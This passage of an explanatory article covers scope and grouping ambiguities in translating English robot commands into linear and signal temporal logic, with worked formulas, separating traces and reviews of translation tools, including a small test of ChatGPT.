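
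As with a U b U c earlier, neither nesting is the cautious choice. The formula (hall U bell) U guests even allows the bell to first ring after the guests arrive, if the robot stays in the hall until it rings, as in "{hall}, {hall, guests}, {bell}, then { } forever".

Nesting to the right is the standard way to describe phases. Dwyer and colleagues use it for an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call and the opening of its doors. Their formula runs through the phases "away", "at the floor", "away", "at the floor" and "away", and the doors may open during any of them. For a limit that applies to the whole execution, Specification Patterns gives a shorter chain:

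¬P W (P W (¬P W (P W G ¬P)))

P can be true for at most two separate stretches, and weak until allows any phase to last forever. The brackets are essential because SRI's translator groups W from the left, so without them the formula would start with ¬P W P. Every trace satisfies that, since P is false until it first becomes true. Each further W then has a left side that is always true, so every trace satisfies the whole formula and P is no longer limited to two stretches.

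Grouping makes no difference in a chain of "until" operators when two neighbouring statements are the same. Katoen lists both p U (p U q) and (p U q) U q as equivalent to p U q.

### Wording that favours one nesting

Dwyer and colleagues classify requirements by meaning and give no rules for commas or word order. The cues below are therefore tendencies, drawn partly from how writers on temporal logic express these formulas in English.

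| Wording | Nesting it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "again and again", "infinitely often", "always eventually" | G F p | The light must come on again and again. |
| "from then on", "henceforth", "for good" | F G p | At some point, the light must come on and stay on from then on. |
| "globally" or "at all times" at the front, with a comma | G over U | At all times, the light stays on until the door opens. |
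| an "until" clause at the front | U over the rest | Until the guests arrive, stay in the hall until the bell rings. |
| "and then" between phases | U nested to the right | Stay in the hall and then in the kitchen until the guests arrive. |

The phrases for repetition have the best support. Cosler and colleagues explain GF as "infinitely often" in their prompt. Dwyer and colleagues found 13 requirements of the form "infinitely often P" written as AG(AF(P)), the equivalent in CTL, a related logic. For a lasting state, De Giacomo and Vardi explain F G p with the words "from then on", and the catalogue page *Universality Property Pattern* lists "Henceforth" as another name for a condition that holds throughout. Cosler and colleagues do not explain FG in their prompt, and they blame this omission for some failed translations.

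"From then on" can also refer to a named event, which removes the need for F. "After the alarm, keep the door shut from then on" fits the "after" pattern in Specification Patterns, G(alarm → G shut). This formula does not require an alarm to occur, whereas F(alarm ∧ G shut) does. The second formula also lets the robot ignore the first alarm and shut the door at a later one.

The temporal word that comes first usually governs the other. Slides from the University of Toronto give the example "The light will always eventually turn green", which naturally means G F green. Word order is a weaker cue when one of the words comes at the end of the sentence. "The light must be on at all times eventually" could mean that the light must at some point come on and stay on, or that at any time it must still come on later.

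A comma helps mainly by showing where an opening phrase ends. A comma before a trailing "until" is weaker evidence. In "the grants must never coincide, until it is allowed", the comma suggests that permission ends the ban, but doesn't show whether the ban returns when permission lapses. "Until the first time it is allowed" would mean ban U a, and "at any time when it is not allowed" would mean G(a ∨ ban).

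## How do "and" and "or" group with the temporal words?

In "Eventually visit the kitchen and the hall", "eventually" can apply to the pair of rooms or to each room separately. If it applies to the pair, the formula is F(kitchen ∧ hall), and the robot must be in both rooms at the same step. If it applies to each room, the formula is (F kitchen) ∧ (F hall), and the visits can be hours apart. English speakers rarely repeat "eventually", "always" or "until" for each item in a list, so a translator has to decide whether to put the whole list under one temporal operator or give each item its own. The choice makes no difference for half of the basic combinations.

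### When splitting changes the meaning

| Joined | Split | Equivalent? | Separating trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(a ∧ b) | (G a) ∧ (G b) | yes | none |
| F(a ∨ b) | (F a) ∨ (F b) | yes | none |
| a U (b ∨ c) | (a U b) ∨ (a U c) | yes | none |
| (a ∧ b) U c | (a U c) ∧ (b U c) | yes | none |
| G(a ∨ b) | (G a) ∨ (G b) | no | {a}, {b}, repeating for ever: satisfies only the joined formula |
| F(a ∧ b) | (F a) ∧ (F b) | no | {a}, {b}, then { } for ever: satisfies only the split formula |
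| a U (b ∧ c) | (a U b) ∧ (a U c) | no | {a, b}, {c}, then { } for ever: satisfies only the split formula |
| (a ∨ b) U c | (a U c) ∨ (b U c) | no | {a}, {b}, {c}, then { } for ever: satisfies only the joined formula |

*Equivalences of LTL Formulas* (Kfoury, 2018), a lecture handout, lists the four equivalences and compares G to "for all" and F to "there exists". If a and b are both true at every step, then each is true at every step, and vice versa, so G splits over "and". If a or b is true at some step, then a is true at some step or b is true at some step, and vice versa, so F splits over "or". The formula p U q requires q at some step and p at every step before it, so the right side of U behaves like F and the left side like G.

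The equivalence for (a ∧ b) U c can be proved in two steps.

- Suppose (a ∧ b) U c is true. Then c holds at some step, and a and b both hold at every step before it. That step makes both a U c and b U c true.
- Suppose a U c and b U c are both true. Then c holds at some step m with a at every step before m, and at some step n with b at every step before n. At the earlier of m and n, c is true, and a and b have both been true at every step before it. So (a ∧ b) U c is true.

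The same argument fails for a U (b ∧ c), because b may hold at step m and c at step n without both ever holding at once. In the separating trace, a and b are true at step 0 and c is true at step 1, so a U b and a U c both hold, but no step has both b and c. Katoen (2007), in *Linear Temporal Logic (2)*, shows the failure for F(a ∧ b) similarly, using a small state machine that always reaches a state with a and a state with b but has no state with both.

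Where the two formulas differ, one always implies the other. With "and", the joined formula is stricter, because both things have to happen at the same step. With "or", the split formula is stricter, because a single alternative has to hold at every step.

"At the next step" raises no such problem, since X splits over both "and" and "or". Weak until (W) follows the same pattern as U. *Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, 2025), a library of machine-checked proofs, includes both splitting laws for W, and the traces in the last two rows of the table also separate the formulas if W replaces U. The four failures also occur on finite traces, since each trace still separates its pair if it stops after the last step listed.

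### "And": together or separately?

A robot cannot be in the kitchen and the hall at once, so no plan can satisfy F(kitchen ∧ hall). The translator should choose (F kitchen) ∧ (F hall) for "eventually visit the kitchen and the hall", even though it is the weaker formula. "Eventually have the lamp and the heater on" is less clear. Both can be on together, and the speaker probably wants that, but a robot following the formula with a separate F for each may switch the lamp off before turning the heater on. Adding "at the same time" or "at some point each" to the command would remove the ambiguity.

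"And" can also suggest an order. F(kitchen ∧ F hall) puts a second "eventually" inside the first and requires a visit to the hall during or after a visit to the kitchen. This lies between the other two in strictness. F(kitchen ∧ hall) implies it, and it implies (F kitchen) ∧ (F hall). The trace "{hall}, {kitchen}, then { } for ever" satisfies the split formula but violates the ordered one. When the order doesn't matter, either room may come first:

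(F a) ∧ (F b) ≡ F(a ∧ F b) ∨ F(b ∧ F a)

"Visit the kitchen and then the hall" favours the ordered formula. If the command leaves out "then", a speaker who mentions the kitchen first may just be listing rooms.

With "until", the right grouping depends on what the atomic propositions mean. For example, "keep the door open until Ann and Ben arrive" could be door U (ann ∧ ben) or (door U ann) ∧ (door U ben).

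- If "ann" means "Ann arrives at this step", the joined formula requires the two to arrive at the same step. If Ann comes at step 3 and Ben at step 5, and neither arrives again, the robot fails whatever it does. The split formula keeps the door open until the later arrival, which is what the speaker wants.
- If "ann" means "Ann has arrived", it stays true once it becomes true, and so does "ben". The two formulas then agree. At the later of the two arrivals both propositions are true, and the split formula has kept the door open up to that step.
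- If "ann" means "Ann is in the room", she may leave before Ben comes. The joined formula waits until both are in the room together, and the split formula does not.

The same trick works for "eventually". If a and b both stay true once they become true, (F a) ∧ (F b) implies F(a ∧ b). A translator who uses propositions like "visited the kitchen" rather than "is in the kitchen" therefore doesn't have to choose between the two formulas.

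Without brackets, the formula has yet another meaning, one that the English sentence cannot have. Under Jackson's order of precedence, door U ann ∧ ben means (door U ann) ∧ ben, which requires Ben to arrive at step 0.

"Until" with "or" is easier. Under both groupings, "Keep the door open until Ann or Ben arrives" lets the robot close the door as soon as either of them arrives.

### "Or": taking turns or choosing one?

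"The red lamp or the green lamp must always be on" can mean G(red ∨ green), which allows the lamps to alternate, or (G red) ∨ (G green), which requires one particular lamp to stay on forever. The first is enough if the lamps are there to keep a corridor lit, but a speaker who has asked the robot to pick a colour and stick to it wants the second.

As with "not always", the stricter formula can conflict with another command. If each lamp must also be off at some point so that someone can change its bulb, (G red) ∨ (G green) becomes impossible, but the lamps can still satisfy G(red ∨ green) by taking turns. Word order helps show which formula is meant. "At all times, the red lamp or the green lamp must be on" favours G(red ∨ green), while "either the red lamp must always be on or the green lamp must" allows only (G red) ∨ (G green).

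The same choice comes up in "keep the red lamp or the green lamp on until the guests arrive". If only the red lamp is on at step 0, only the green lamp is on at step 1, and the guests arrive at step 2, the robot satisfies (red ∨ green) U guests but violates (red U guests) ∨ (green U guests), because neither lamp was on for the whole wait.

One of the 36 sentences that Cosler and colleagues collected from experts has this ambiguity: "One of the following aps will hold at all instances: a,b,c". ("Aps" are atomic propositions.) The reference formula is G(a ∨ b ∨ c), which allows a different proposition to hold at each step, rather than (G a) ∨ (G b) ∨ (G c), which requires a single proposition to hold throughout. A trace that repeats {a}, {b}, {c} forever satisfies the first formula but not the second.

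The excluded reading is also a plausible reading of the English. "One of the following" comes before "at all instances", and in "one of the guards will be at the door all night" the same order naturally suggests a single guard. The sentence allows the expert's reading too, so a translator who couldn't consult the expert would have to guess. Cosler and colleagues accepted only the expert's meaning when they scored translations, so a translation that followed the other reading would have been marked wrong. Their tool translated the sentence correctly with the language model Codex. With another model, Bloom, the tool succeeded only when given Codex's partial translations. Bloom's failure without them doesn't by itself show that it produced the excluded reading.

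"One of" could also mean "exactly one of", which would forbid a and b from both holding. This ambiguity concerns the phrase's meaning rather than its scope, so brackets cannot express the difference.

#### "Again and again"

"Or" stops causing trouble when the command is about repetition. "Visit the kitchen or the hall again and again" has only one meaning, because G F splits over "or":

G F(a ∨ b) ≡ (G F a) ∨ (G F b)

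If the robot visits one room or the other infinitely often, it must visit at least one of them infinitely often, because two finite numbers of visits add up to a finite number. Kfoury lists a version of this law under the heading "perhaps surprising". It is surprising because G alone does not distribute over "or", but it does here because the F inside it lets the robot skip any number of steps between visits.

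The grouping of "and" still matters with G F. A robot that alternates between the kitchen and the hall forever satisfies (G F kitchen) ∧ (G F hall), but G F(kitchen ∧ hall) requires it to be in both rooms at once, infinitely often. F G, "always from some point on", does the reverse and splits over "and" but not over "or". It splits over "and" because both conditions hold for good from the later of their two starting points. For "or", suppose two lamps alternate forever, with one always lit. Then F G(lamp1 ∨ lamp2) is true, but (F G lamp1) ∨ (F G lamp2) is false because neither lamp stays on for good.

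### "And" and "or" in the same command

"Visit the kitchen or the hall and the bedroom" has a second kind of grouping ambiguity, which doesn't depend on temporal words. "The hall" can group with what comes before it, as in "(the kitchen or the hall) and the bedroom", or with what comes after it, as in "the kitchen or (the hall and the bedroom)".

- ((F kitchen) ∨ (F hall)) ∧ (F bedroom) requires the bedroom and one of the other two rooms.
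- (F kitchen) ∨ ((F hall) ∧ (F bedroom)) allows the robot to visit only the kitchen.

The trace "{kitchen}, then { } for ever" satisfies only the formula that makes the bedroom optional. Every trace that satisfies the other formula satisfies both, because it includes the bedroom and either the kitchen or the hall. The kitchen alone is enough for the first formula, and so are the hall and bedroom together. A robot that can't determine which formula is meant can therefore satisfy both by visiting the bedroom and one of the other rooms, unless something forbids the bedroom.

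"Either" and "both" can show grouping in place of brackets. "Visit either the kitchen or the hall, and also the bedroom" makes the bedroom compulsory, while "visit the kitchen, or both the hall and the bedroom" leaves it optional. Repeating the verb also helps, as in "visit the kitchen or the hall and visit the bedroom". A final phrase such as "while avoiding the stairs" may apply to every alternative or only the last.

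Without brackets, the formula's grouping depends on the parser's precedence rules. A common convention in logic and programming ranks ∧ above ∨, which would make the bedroom optional. Jackson puts ∧ and ∨ on the same level, so his ranking doesn't determine which applies first. In Sickert's general notation for LTL, "and" binds more tightly than "or", but in his notation for negation normal form in the same document, where "not" applies only to atomic propositions, "or" binds more tightly than "and". Copying F kitchen ∨ F hall ∧ F bedroom from one notation into the other would therefore change whether the bedroom is compulsory, even with the same operators in the same order.

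### "Not" with "and" and "or"

"Do not enter the kitchen and the hall" inherits the ambiguity of "visit the kitchen and the hall" and adds another, because "and" can also join two separate bans. There are three formulas to choose from:

| Trace | (G ¬kitchen) ∧ (G ¬hall) | (G ¬kitchen) ∨ (G ¬hall) | G ¬(kitchen ∧ hall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kitchen: {kitchen}, then { } for ever | false | true | true |
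| One after the other: {kitchen}, {hall}, then { } for ever | false | false | true |
| Both at once: {kitchen, hall}, then { } for ever | false | false | false |

The formulas are ordered from strictest to weakest. (G ¬kitchen) ∧ (G ¬hall) bans both rooms. (G ¬kitchen) ∨ (G ¬hall) is equivalent to ¬((F kitchen) ∧ (F hall)), so the robot may enter either room but not both, even at different times. G ¬(kitchen ∧ hall) only forbids being in both rooms at once, so a robot that can't be in two rooms at once always satisfies it.

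The most likely reading depends on what the command is about. "Do not enter the kitchen and the hall" probably bans both rooms, since a ban on being in both at once would be pointless. "Do not run the heater and the air conditioner" probably forbids running them at the same time. If a robot is painting a single wall, "Do not use the blue paint and the green paint" may mean that it should choose one colour and keep to it.

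English speakers normally take "do not enter the kitchen or the hall" to ban both rooms, which is G ¬(kitchen ∨ hall), or equivalently (G ¬kitchen) ∧ (G ¬hall). Adding "I forget which" moves "or" outside the negation, so the command bans only one room, as in (G ¬kitchen) ∨ (G ¬hall). A robot that can't find out which room is off limits should still stay out of both.

De Morgan's rules, which Katoen lists among his transformations, turn ¬(p ∧ q) into ¬p ∨ ¬q and ¬(p ∨ q) into ¬p ∧ ¬q. They also hold inside a temporal operator, so G ¬(kitchen ∧ hall) is equivalent to G(¬kitchen ∨ ¬hall). But G doesn't distribute over "or", so it is a mistake to split this into (G ¬kitchen) ∨ (G ¬hall), which permanently bans one of the rooms.

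When each half of the command has its own verb, "not" may apply only to the first half. "Do not open the door and ring the bell" can be a ban followed by an order, (G ¬door) ∧ (F bell), where "door" means that the robot opens the door. A comma after "door" makes this reading more likely, but most speakers rule it out if "or" replaces "and".

Other requirements can also show which reading is intended. Cosler and colleagues give a formula for two processes that share a resource:

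G(r0 → F g0) ∧ G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G ¬(g0 ∧ g1)

Suppose two processes share a resource. Every request r must eventually receive a grant g, and the two processes' grants must never hold at the same time. The English, however, says only "grant 0 and grant 1 must not hold". If this bans both grants permanently, a single request makes the requirements impossible to satisfy. If it permanently bans one of them, the process that needs that grant can never make a request without violating the requirements. Only G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) lets both processes use the resource.

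These readings are easy to mix up, as an example in one of Cosler and colleagues' longer prompts shows. The sentence begins "a and b never occur at the same time" and then requires one of them at every step. The prompt's explanation of "a and b never occur" is that "neither a nor b hold" at any position, which is the strictest reading and contradicts the requirement at the end of the sentence. With "at the same time", the first part should be translated as G ¬(a ∧ b), and the whole sentence as (G ¬(a ∧ b)) ∧ G(a ∨ b).

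### nl2spec's showcase sentence

Cosler and colleagues' showcase sentence, "a holds until b holds or always a holds", can be grouped in two ways, which the separating-trace test earlier showed to be equivalent. In the published version of their paper, the expert's formula is (a U b) ∨ (G a), and the tool's output is a U (b ∨ G a). Cosler and colleagues treat the output as a mistake and fix it by adding brackets to one of the tool's partial translations, after which the tool "translates as intended".

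The repair therefore doesn't change the meaning. The splitting law for U makes a U (b ∨ G a) equivalent to (a U b) ∨ (a U (G a)), and a U (G a) is equivalent to G a. The result is (a U b) ∨ G a, which is equivalent to a W b, the formula that both the expert and the tool wrote.

Treating the output as a mistake may have lowered the tool's score. Cosler and colleagues say they counted a translation as correct if it matched the expert's intended meaning, and this output did from the start. They marked 20 of the 36 initial translations wrong, probably including this one, since they describe it as needing repair. They also later used the sentence as one of four worked examples in a prompt, and the tool had previously failed on three of those four. If they did mark this translation wrong, the tool's score before any human help should be 17 out of 36 (47.2%) instead of 16 (44.4%).

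An automatic equivalence check, such as Spot's, avoids the problem. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a translation system built on small language models, counts any formula logically equivalent to the expected one as correct in its main accuracy results.

The brackets would matter if the sentence mentioned a third proposition. "a holds until b holds or always c holds" could mean (a U b) ∨ (G c) or a U (b ∨ G c). The trace "{a}, then {c} forever" satisfies the second formula, because a holds at step 0 and c holds from step 1 onward. It doesn't satisfy the first, because b never holds and c is false at step 0.

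Another of the experts' sentences has both a harmless ambiguity and one that changes the meaning. It requires that, if b holds, "in the next step, c holds until a holds or always c holds". The reference formula is b → X((c U a) ∨ G c). Moving "or always c holds" inside the "until" makes no difference, for the same reason as before. Moving it outside "in the next step" changes the meaning, because in b → ((X(c U a)) ∨ G c), "always c" starts at step 0 instead of step 1. The trace "{b}, then {c} for ever" satisfies the reference formula but violates this one.

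## How much of a command does "while avoiding A" or "within ten seconds" cover?

A phrase at the end of a command can apply to the last thing mentioned or to everything before it. In "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", it is unclear whether a robot that goes to B must also avoid A. A time limit can also be ambiguous about when the seconds start.

### Time intervals in STL

Signal temporal logic (STL) is similar to LTL but describes measured quantities such as position and speed. Its atomic propositions depend on the values of those quantities, and its temporal operators have time intervals. F[0,10] B means that the robot is in region B at some point in the next ten seconds, and G[0,10] ¬A means that it stays outside region A throughout that time. The formula p U[0,10] q requires q to become true within ten seconds and p to hold until then.

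An interval counts from the moment its part of the formula has to be true, so moving an operator can change when the count starts. In F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15] C), the fifteen seconds start when the robot is in B. If it reaches B at second 10, it has until second 25 to reach C.

### Avoiding A for one destination or both

Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give two formulas for the command about B and C:

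- Local: F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)
- Global: F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

Suppose the robot drives through A at second 3 and reaches B at second 6. This satisfies the local formula, where A appears only in connection with C, but violates the global one.

The global formula is strictly stronger, so a robot that can't tell which reading is meant can satisfy both by following the global one. This fails if the robot can't reach C in time and the only quick route to B leads through A. The robot then can't satisfy the global formula, but it can still satisfy the local one by going to B.

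The reason for avoiding A often shows which reading the speaker intends. If A is a wet floor, it is just as slippery on the way to B as on the way to C, which favours the global reading. The speaker can also make the scope clear by moving the phrase. "While avoiding A, reach B or C within 10 seconds" is global, and "within 10 seconds, reach C while avoiding A, or reach B" is local.

### Keeping every parse

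Fushimi and colleagues built a translator that returns all the readings it finds instead of choosing one. It works in three stages.

1. A parser called depccg produces up to 40 parse trees for the sentence and gives each a score. It uses combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word has a category that determines what it can combine with.
2. A second program, ccg2lambda, builds a formula from each tree using fixed templates. "Reach B" becomes F B and "avoid A" becomes G ¬A, both with an empty slot for the interval, which "within 10 seconds" fills with [0,10]. "Or" becomes ∨, and "while" becomes ∧.
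3. The translator discards incomplete formulas, merges those that its rules recognise as equivalent, and adds up the scores of the trees behind each one. It then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.

The templates are fixed, so the readings differ only in how the trees combine them. In the main example, one tree joins "while avoiding A" to "reach C", and another joins it to "reach B or reach C".

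Fushimi and colleagues tried the method on twelve sentences, after listing the readings of each by hand. They found one reading each for the first seven, such as "Reach B within 10 seconds while avoiding A", and the translator returned one formula for each. It also returned exactly the readings they had listed for the other five, all of which end in "while avoiding A":

| Sentence, without the final "while avoiding A" | Readings | Scores |
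|---|---|---|
| S8: Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C | 2 | 0.68, 0.32 |
| S9: Reach B within 10 seconds or reach C within 15 seconds | 2 | 0.86, 0.14 |
| S10: Reach B within 10 seconds and then reach C within 15 seconds | 2 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| S11: S10 with "and then reach D within 5 seconds" added | 3 | 0.93, 0.06, 0.01 |
| S12: S10 with "or reach D within 5 seconds" added | 5 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02, 0.01, 0.0001 |

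The final phrase can attach to any unit that ends just before it, and this determines the number of readings. In S11, it can cover the trip to D, the trips to C and D, or all three trips, but not the trip to B alone.

S12 has more readings because "and then" and "or" can also group in two ways. If the command means "B, and then either C or D", the phrase can cover D, the choice between C and D, or the whole command. If it means "either B and then C, or just D", the phrase can cover D or the whole command. A plan satisfies all five readings if it reaches B and then C within their limits and stays out of A for the first 25 seconds.

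#### What the scores measure

In S8 to S11, the reading on which the robot avoids A only during the last task scores highest, with 0.68 in S8 and 0.99 in S10. In S12, the top two readings are nearly tied, with 0.50 for applying "while avoiding A" to both C and D and 0.48 for applying it only to D.

The parser bases these scores on the words' categories and the links between words, without any information about what is in region A, so they don't measure what users want. Someone who says S10 about a wet floor probably wants the robot to avoid it on the way to B as well, but the parser gives that reading only 0.01. A formula can also rank higher because several trees produce it and their scores are added together.

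The perfect match with the hand-made lists mainly shows that the method works on the patterns it was designed for, because Fushimi and colleagues chose the sentences, wrote the templates and decided which readings counted. They describe the sentences as case studies, not a large benchmark, and note that parser errors could affect the output.

Experts can also misjudge which requirements are ambiguous. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019), two authors independently matched 436 requirements from robotics projects to a catalogue of patterns. At least one of them marked 102 requirements as ambiguous. For another 156, neither saw an ambiguity, but they chose different patterns. Some of these disagreements may not be about scope, but they show that two experts can each find a requirement clear and still understand it differently.

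### ChatGPT on the same sentences

Fushimi and colleagues also gave S8 to S12 to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 Thinking, on 29 March 2026. They used a new chat for each sentence and asked for a numbered list of STL formulas without duplicates. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, and 11 of them matched one of the 14 readings on their lists. It found every reading of S8, S9 and S11, four of the five for S12, and neither of the two for S10. For each sentence, it returned as many formulas as there were readings on the list, even when the formulas were wrong.

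The paper sorts the three failures into two classes. Two are scope or anchoring mismatches, in which the ban on A is at the wrong level of the formula or lasts for the wrong time. The third is an unsupported extra reading, which matches no parse of the sentence.

S10 shows how much the position of the ban matters. The three formulas below are the two listed readings and ChatGPT's first answer:

- Local: F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15] C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A)
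- Global: F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15] C) ∧ G[0,25] ¬A
- ChatGPT: F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15](C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A))

In the local formula, the ban on A is beside F[0,15] C, so the ban and the time limit both start when the robot is in B. ChatGPT put the ban inside that F with C, so the ban starts only when the robot reaches C, and the robot can drive through A on the way.

In the table, the robot is in each region only at the seconds shown.

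| Path | Local | Global | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at second 4, A at 7, C at 10 | false | false | true |
| A at second 2, B at 4, C at 10 | true | false | true |
| B at second 4, C at 10, A at 22 | true | false | false |
| B at second 10, C at 25, A at 30 | true | true | false |

On the first path, the robot enters A between B and C, which ChatGPT's formula allows but both listed readings forbid. The last path satisfies both readings but breaks ChatGPT's formula, because the robot enters A five seconds after reaching C. So the formula is neither stricter nor weaker than either reading. It is a wrong translation, because "reach C while avoiding A" can't mean avoiding A only from the arrival at C onward.

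ChatGPT's second answer for S10 adds (G[0,10] ¬A ∧ F[0,10] B) to the first. The authors class this answer as an unsupported extra reading. It looks like an attempt at the global reading, with one ban for each part of the trip, but the second ban still starts only when the robot reaches C. If the robot reaches B at second 4 and C at second 15, it can enter A at second 12 without breaking either ban.

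The error in S12 is about the length of the ban. One of ChatGPT's formulas is:

G[0,15] ¬A ∧ (F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15] C) ∨ F[0,5] D)

The trip to B and then C can take 25 seconds, so a ban on entering A that covers the whole command has to last that long. This formula allows a robot that reaches B at second 8 and C at second 20 to pass through A at second 17.

This small test used one prompt and one model, which is no longer OpenAI's newest. Fushimi and colleagues say a different prompt might do better, although they count sensitivity to the prompt as a drawback. The prompt also allowed only the operators F, G, "and" and "or". This ruled out "until", which would have made the ban in S10 easiest to place.

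### What does "within ten seconds" limit, and from when?

A time phrase can also cover one task or several. In "Reach B or reach C within 10 seconds", the deadline may apply to both tasks, as in F[0,10](B ∨ C), or only to reaching C, as in (F B) ∨ (F[0,10] C). A robot that first reaches B at second 30 and never reaches C satisfies only the second formula.

The twelve sentences mostly avoid this problem. They put the time phrase at the front, give each trip its own limit, or use a single verb, as in "Reach B or C within 10 seconds". Fushimi and colleagues' translator also needs explicit time limits, and they say it can't yet handle tasks without them in a principled way.

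It may be unclear when a time limit starts, even when it is clear which task the limit applies to. "Reach B within 10 seconds and then reach C within 15 seconds" can give the robot 15 seconds to reach C, counted either from its arrival at B or from the start of the run. If the robot reaches B at second 8 and C at second 20, it meets the limit for C under the first reading but not under the second.

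Fushimi and colleagues list only one reading for this sentence. Their formulas for longer sequences count each limit from the previous arrival, which gives F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15] C). Counting from the start takes a longer formula, with one alternative for each second at which the robot might be in B:

(F[0,0] B ∧ F[0,15] C) ∨ (F[1,1] B ∧ F[1,15] C) ∨ … ∨ (F[10,10] B ∧ F[10,15] C)

F[1,1] B means the robot is in B exactly one second after the start, and F[1,15] C requires it to be in C at some point between seconds 1 and 15. This reading is stricter than the nested formula, since a robot that reaches C by second 15 also reaches it within fifteen seconds of B.

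The numbers in a command can show which starting point the speaker means. One of the twelve sentences asks for B within 10 seconds, then C within 15, then D within 5. If all three limits counted from the start, the robot would have to finish within five seconds, and the limits for B and C would be pointless. Each limit must therefore count from the previous arrival.

The meaning of the task can show it too. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, describe a command that tells a mining robot to fetch an explosive charge, blast a vein, "get out of the blast zone within 60 seconds" and go back to the exit. The sixty seconds can sensibly start only when the robot places the charge, and they limit the escape from the blast zone, not the return to the exit. LTL has no time intervals, so the formula uses an atomic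 proposition for the deadline:

G(explosive → ((¬deadline_60) U (¬blast_zone)))

Whenever the robot places a charge, it must be outside the blast zone before the deadline passes. The implication arrow ties the time limit to placing the charge, and returning to the exit is a separate requirement.

### How long does "while" last?

"Reach C while avoiding A" has only one task, so "while avoiding A" clearly attaches to it, but it is unclear when the robot may enter A. In LTL, the two main candidates are (¬A) U C, which bans A only until the robot reaches C, and F C ∧ G ¬A, which bans A forever. The trace "{ }, {C}, {A}, then { } forever" satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The second implies the first, because a robot that reaches C and never enters A has stayed out of A on the way.

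A time limit adds a possibility between these two. For "Reach C within 10 seconds while avoiding A", the ban can end on arrival, end when the ten seconds are up, or last for ever:

| Path | (¬A) U[0,10] C | F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A | F[0,10] C ∧ G ¬A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C at second 3, then never A | true | true | true |
| C at second 3, A at 12 | true | true | false |
| C at second 3, A at 6 | true | false | false |

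Fushimi and colleagues' templates always give the middle formula, because they translate "while" as "and" and give the ban the same time limit as the task. Under the global reading of S10, the robot must therefore stay out of A for 25 seconds, even if it has reached both destinations by second 5. Their method allows for ambiguity in how much of the command "while avoiding A" covers, but not in how long the ban lasts.

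Catalogues of robot commands list temporary and permanent bans separately. Menghi and colleagues call the temporary ban, (¬A) U p, "past avoidance" and the permanent ban, G ¬A, "global avoidance". Schön and colleagues call them "avoid until" and "avoid". A translator that uses either catalogue has to choose between the two bans whenever a command says "while avoiding". Schön and colleagues translate "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" with the permanent ban. The word "never" supports that choice, but "while avoiding parking lot 2" would be less clear.

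Researchers who train robots and software agents by reinforcement learning often use the temporary ban for a trip with a destination. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes "reach-avoid" tasks of this form:

(¬a) U (b ∧ ((¬c) U (d ∧ ((¬e) U f))))

The agent avoids a until it reaches b, then avoids c until it reaches d, and then avoids e until it reaches f. Each ban ends on arrival, so the agent may enter a on its way to d. For tasks that never end, such as visiting several places infinitely often, the same work uses a permanent ban, G ¬b. This fits the English, because "while" has no endpoint when there is no final arrival.

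The wording of a task does not always make clear how long a restriction lasts. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) includes "eventually reach region C while avoiding region D" in an example task, which does not specify whether the agent may enter D after reaching C. "Avoid D on the way to C" would allow this, while "reach C and never enter D" would forbid it.

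If the ban ends on arrival, "until" also removes the anchoring problem in S10:

- Local: F[0,10](B ∧ ((¬A) U[0,15] C))
- Global: (¬A) U[0,10] (B ∧ ((¬A) U[0,15] C))

The ban and the trip to C now belong to the same operator, so they start and end together. The translator also doesn't have to add 10 and 15 to work out how long the global ban should last.

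## Does the command apply every time or only once?

"When the bell rings, go to the kitchen" doesn't say how many rings it covers. The robot may have to answer every ring, only the first one, or only a ring that is already under way when it receives the command. Each reading has its own formula:

- Every ring: G(bell → F kitchen)
- First ring: (¬bell) W (bell ∧ F kitchen)
- Ring at the start: bell → F kitchen

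The first-ring formula is true if the robot reaches the kitchen when the bell first rings or at some later step. It is also true if the bell never rings, because it uses weak until.

| Trace | Every ring | First ring | Ring at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rings, and the robot answers only the first: {bell}, {kitchen}, {bell}, then { } for ever | false | true | true |
| One late ring and no visit: { }, {bell}, then { } for ever | false | false | true |
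| One ring at step 0 and no visit: {bell}, then { } for ever | false | false | false |

The formulas are ordered from strictest to weakest. If the robot answers every ring, it answers the first one, and if it answers the first one, it answers any ring at step 0. If the intended reading is unclear, the robot can therefore satisfy all of them by answering every ring, unless another command limits its visits. For example, if it must also visit the kitchen at most once, and the bell rings again after that visit, it can obey the first-ring reading but not the every-ring one.

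The readings also differ in whether the robot can ever finish the job. Once the bell has rung and the robot has made its visit, nothing that happens later can make the first-ring formula false. The every-ring formula can still become false after any number of visits, because the bell may ring again without a visit following.

All three formulas refer to individual steps, but a single ring can last several. Suppose the bell rings for three steps and the robot is in the kitchen only at the middle one: {bell}, {bell, kitchen}, {bell}, then { } for ever. Most people would say that the robot answered the ring, but G(bell → F kitchen) is false because the robot is not in the kitchen at or after the last step of ringing. Defining "bell" as "the bell starts ringing at this step" solves the problem.

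### Habitual and episodic readings

Many English sentences, standing alone, can be read either as habitual, holding on every occasion of some kind, or as episodic, concerning a single occasion. Gordon's *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* gives the example "The door will open when you approach", which can describe how the door always behaves or what it will do on one approach. The explanation, which Gordon takes from Declerck's *When-Clauses and Temporal Structure* (1997), is that a speaker can describe each instance of a habit with the same sentence that describes the habit as a whole.

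Some languages have two words where English has "when", but the choice of word doesn't always show whether a command applies once or every time. Danish uses *da* for a single occasion in the past and *når* for habits and for the future. Since a command is about the future, a Danish speaker would use *når* for the bell under either reading.

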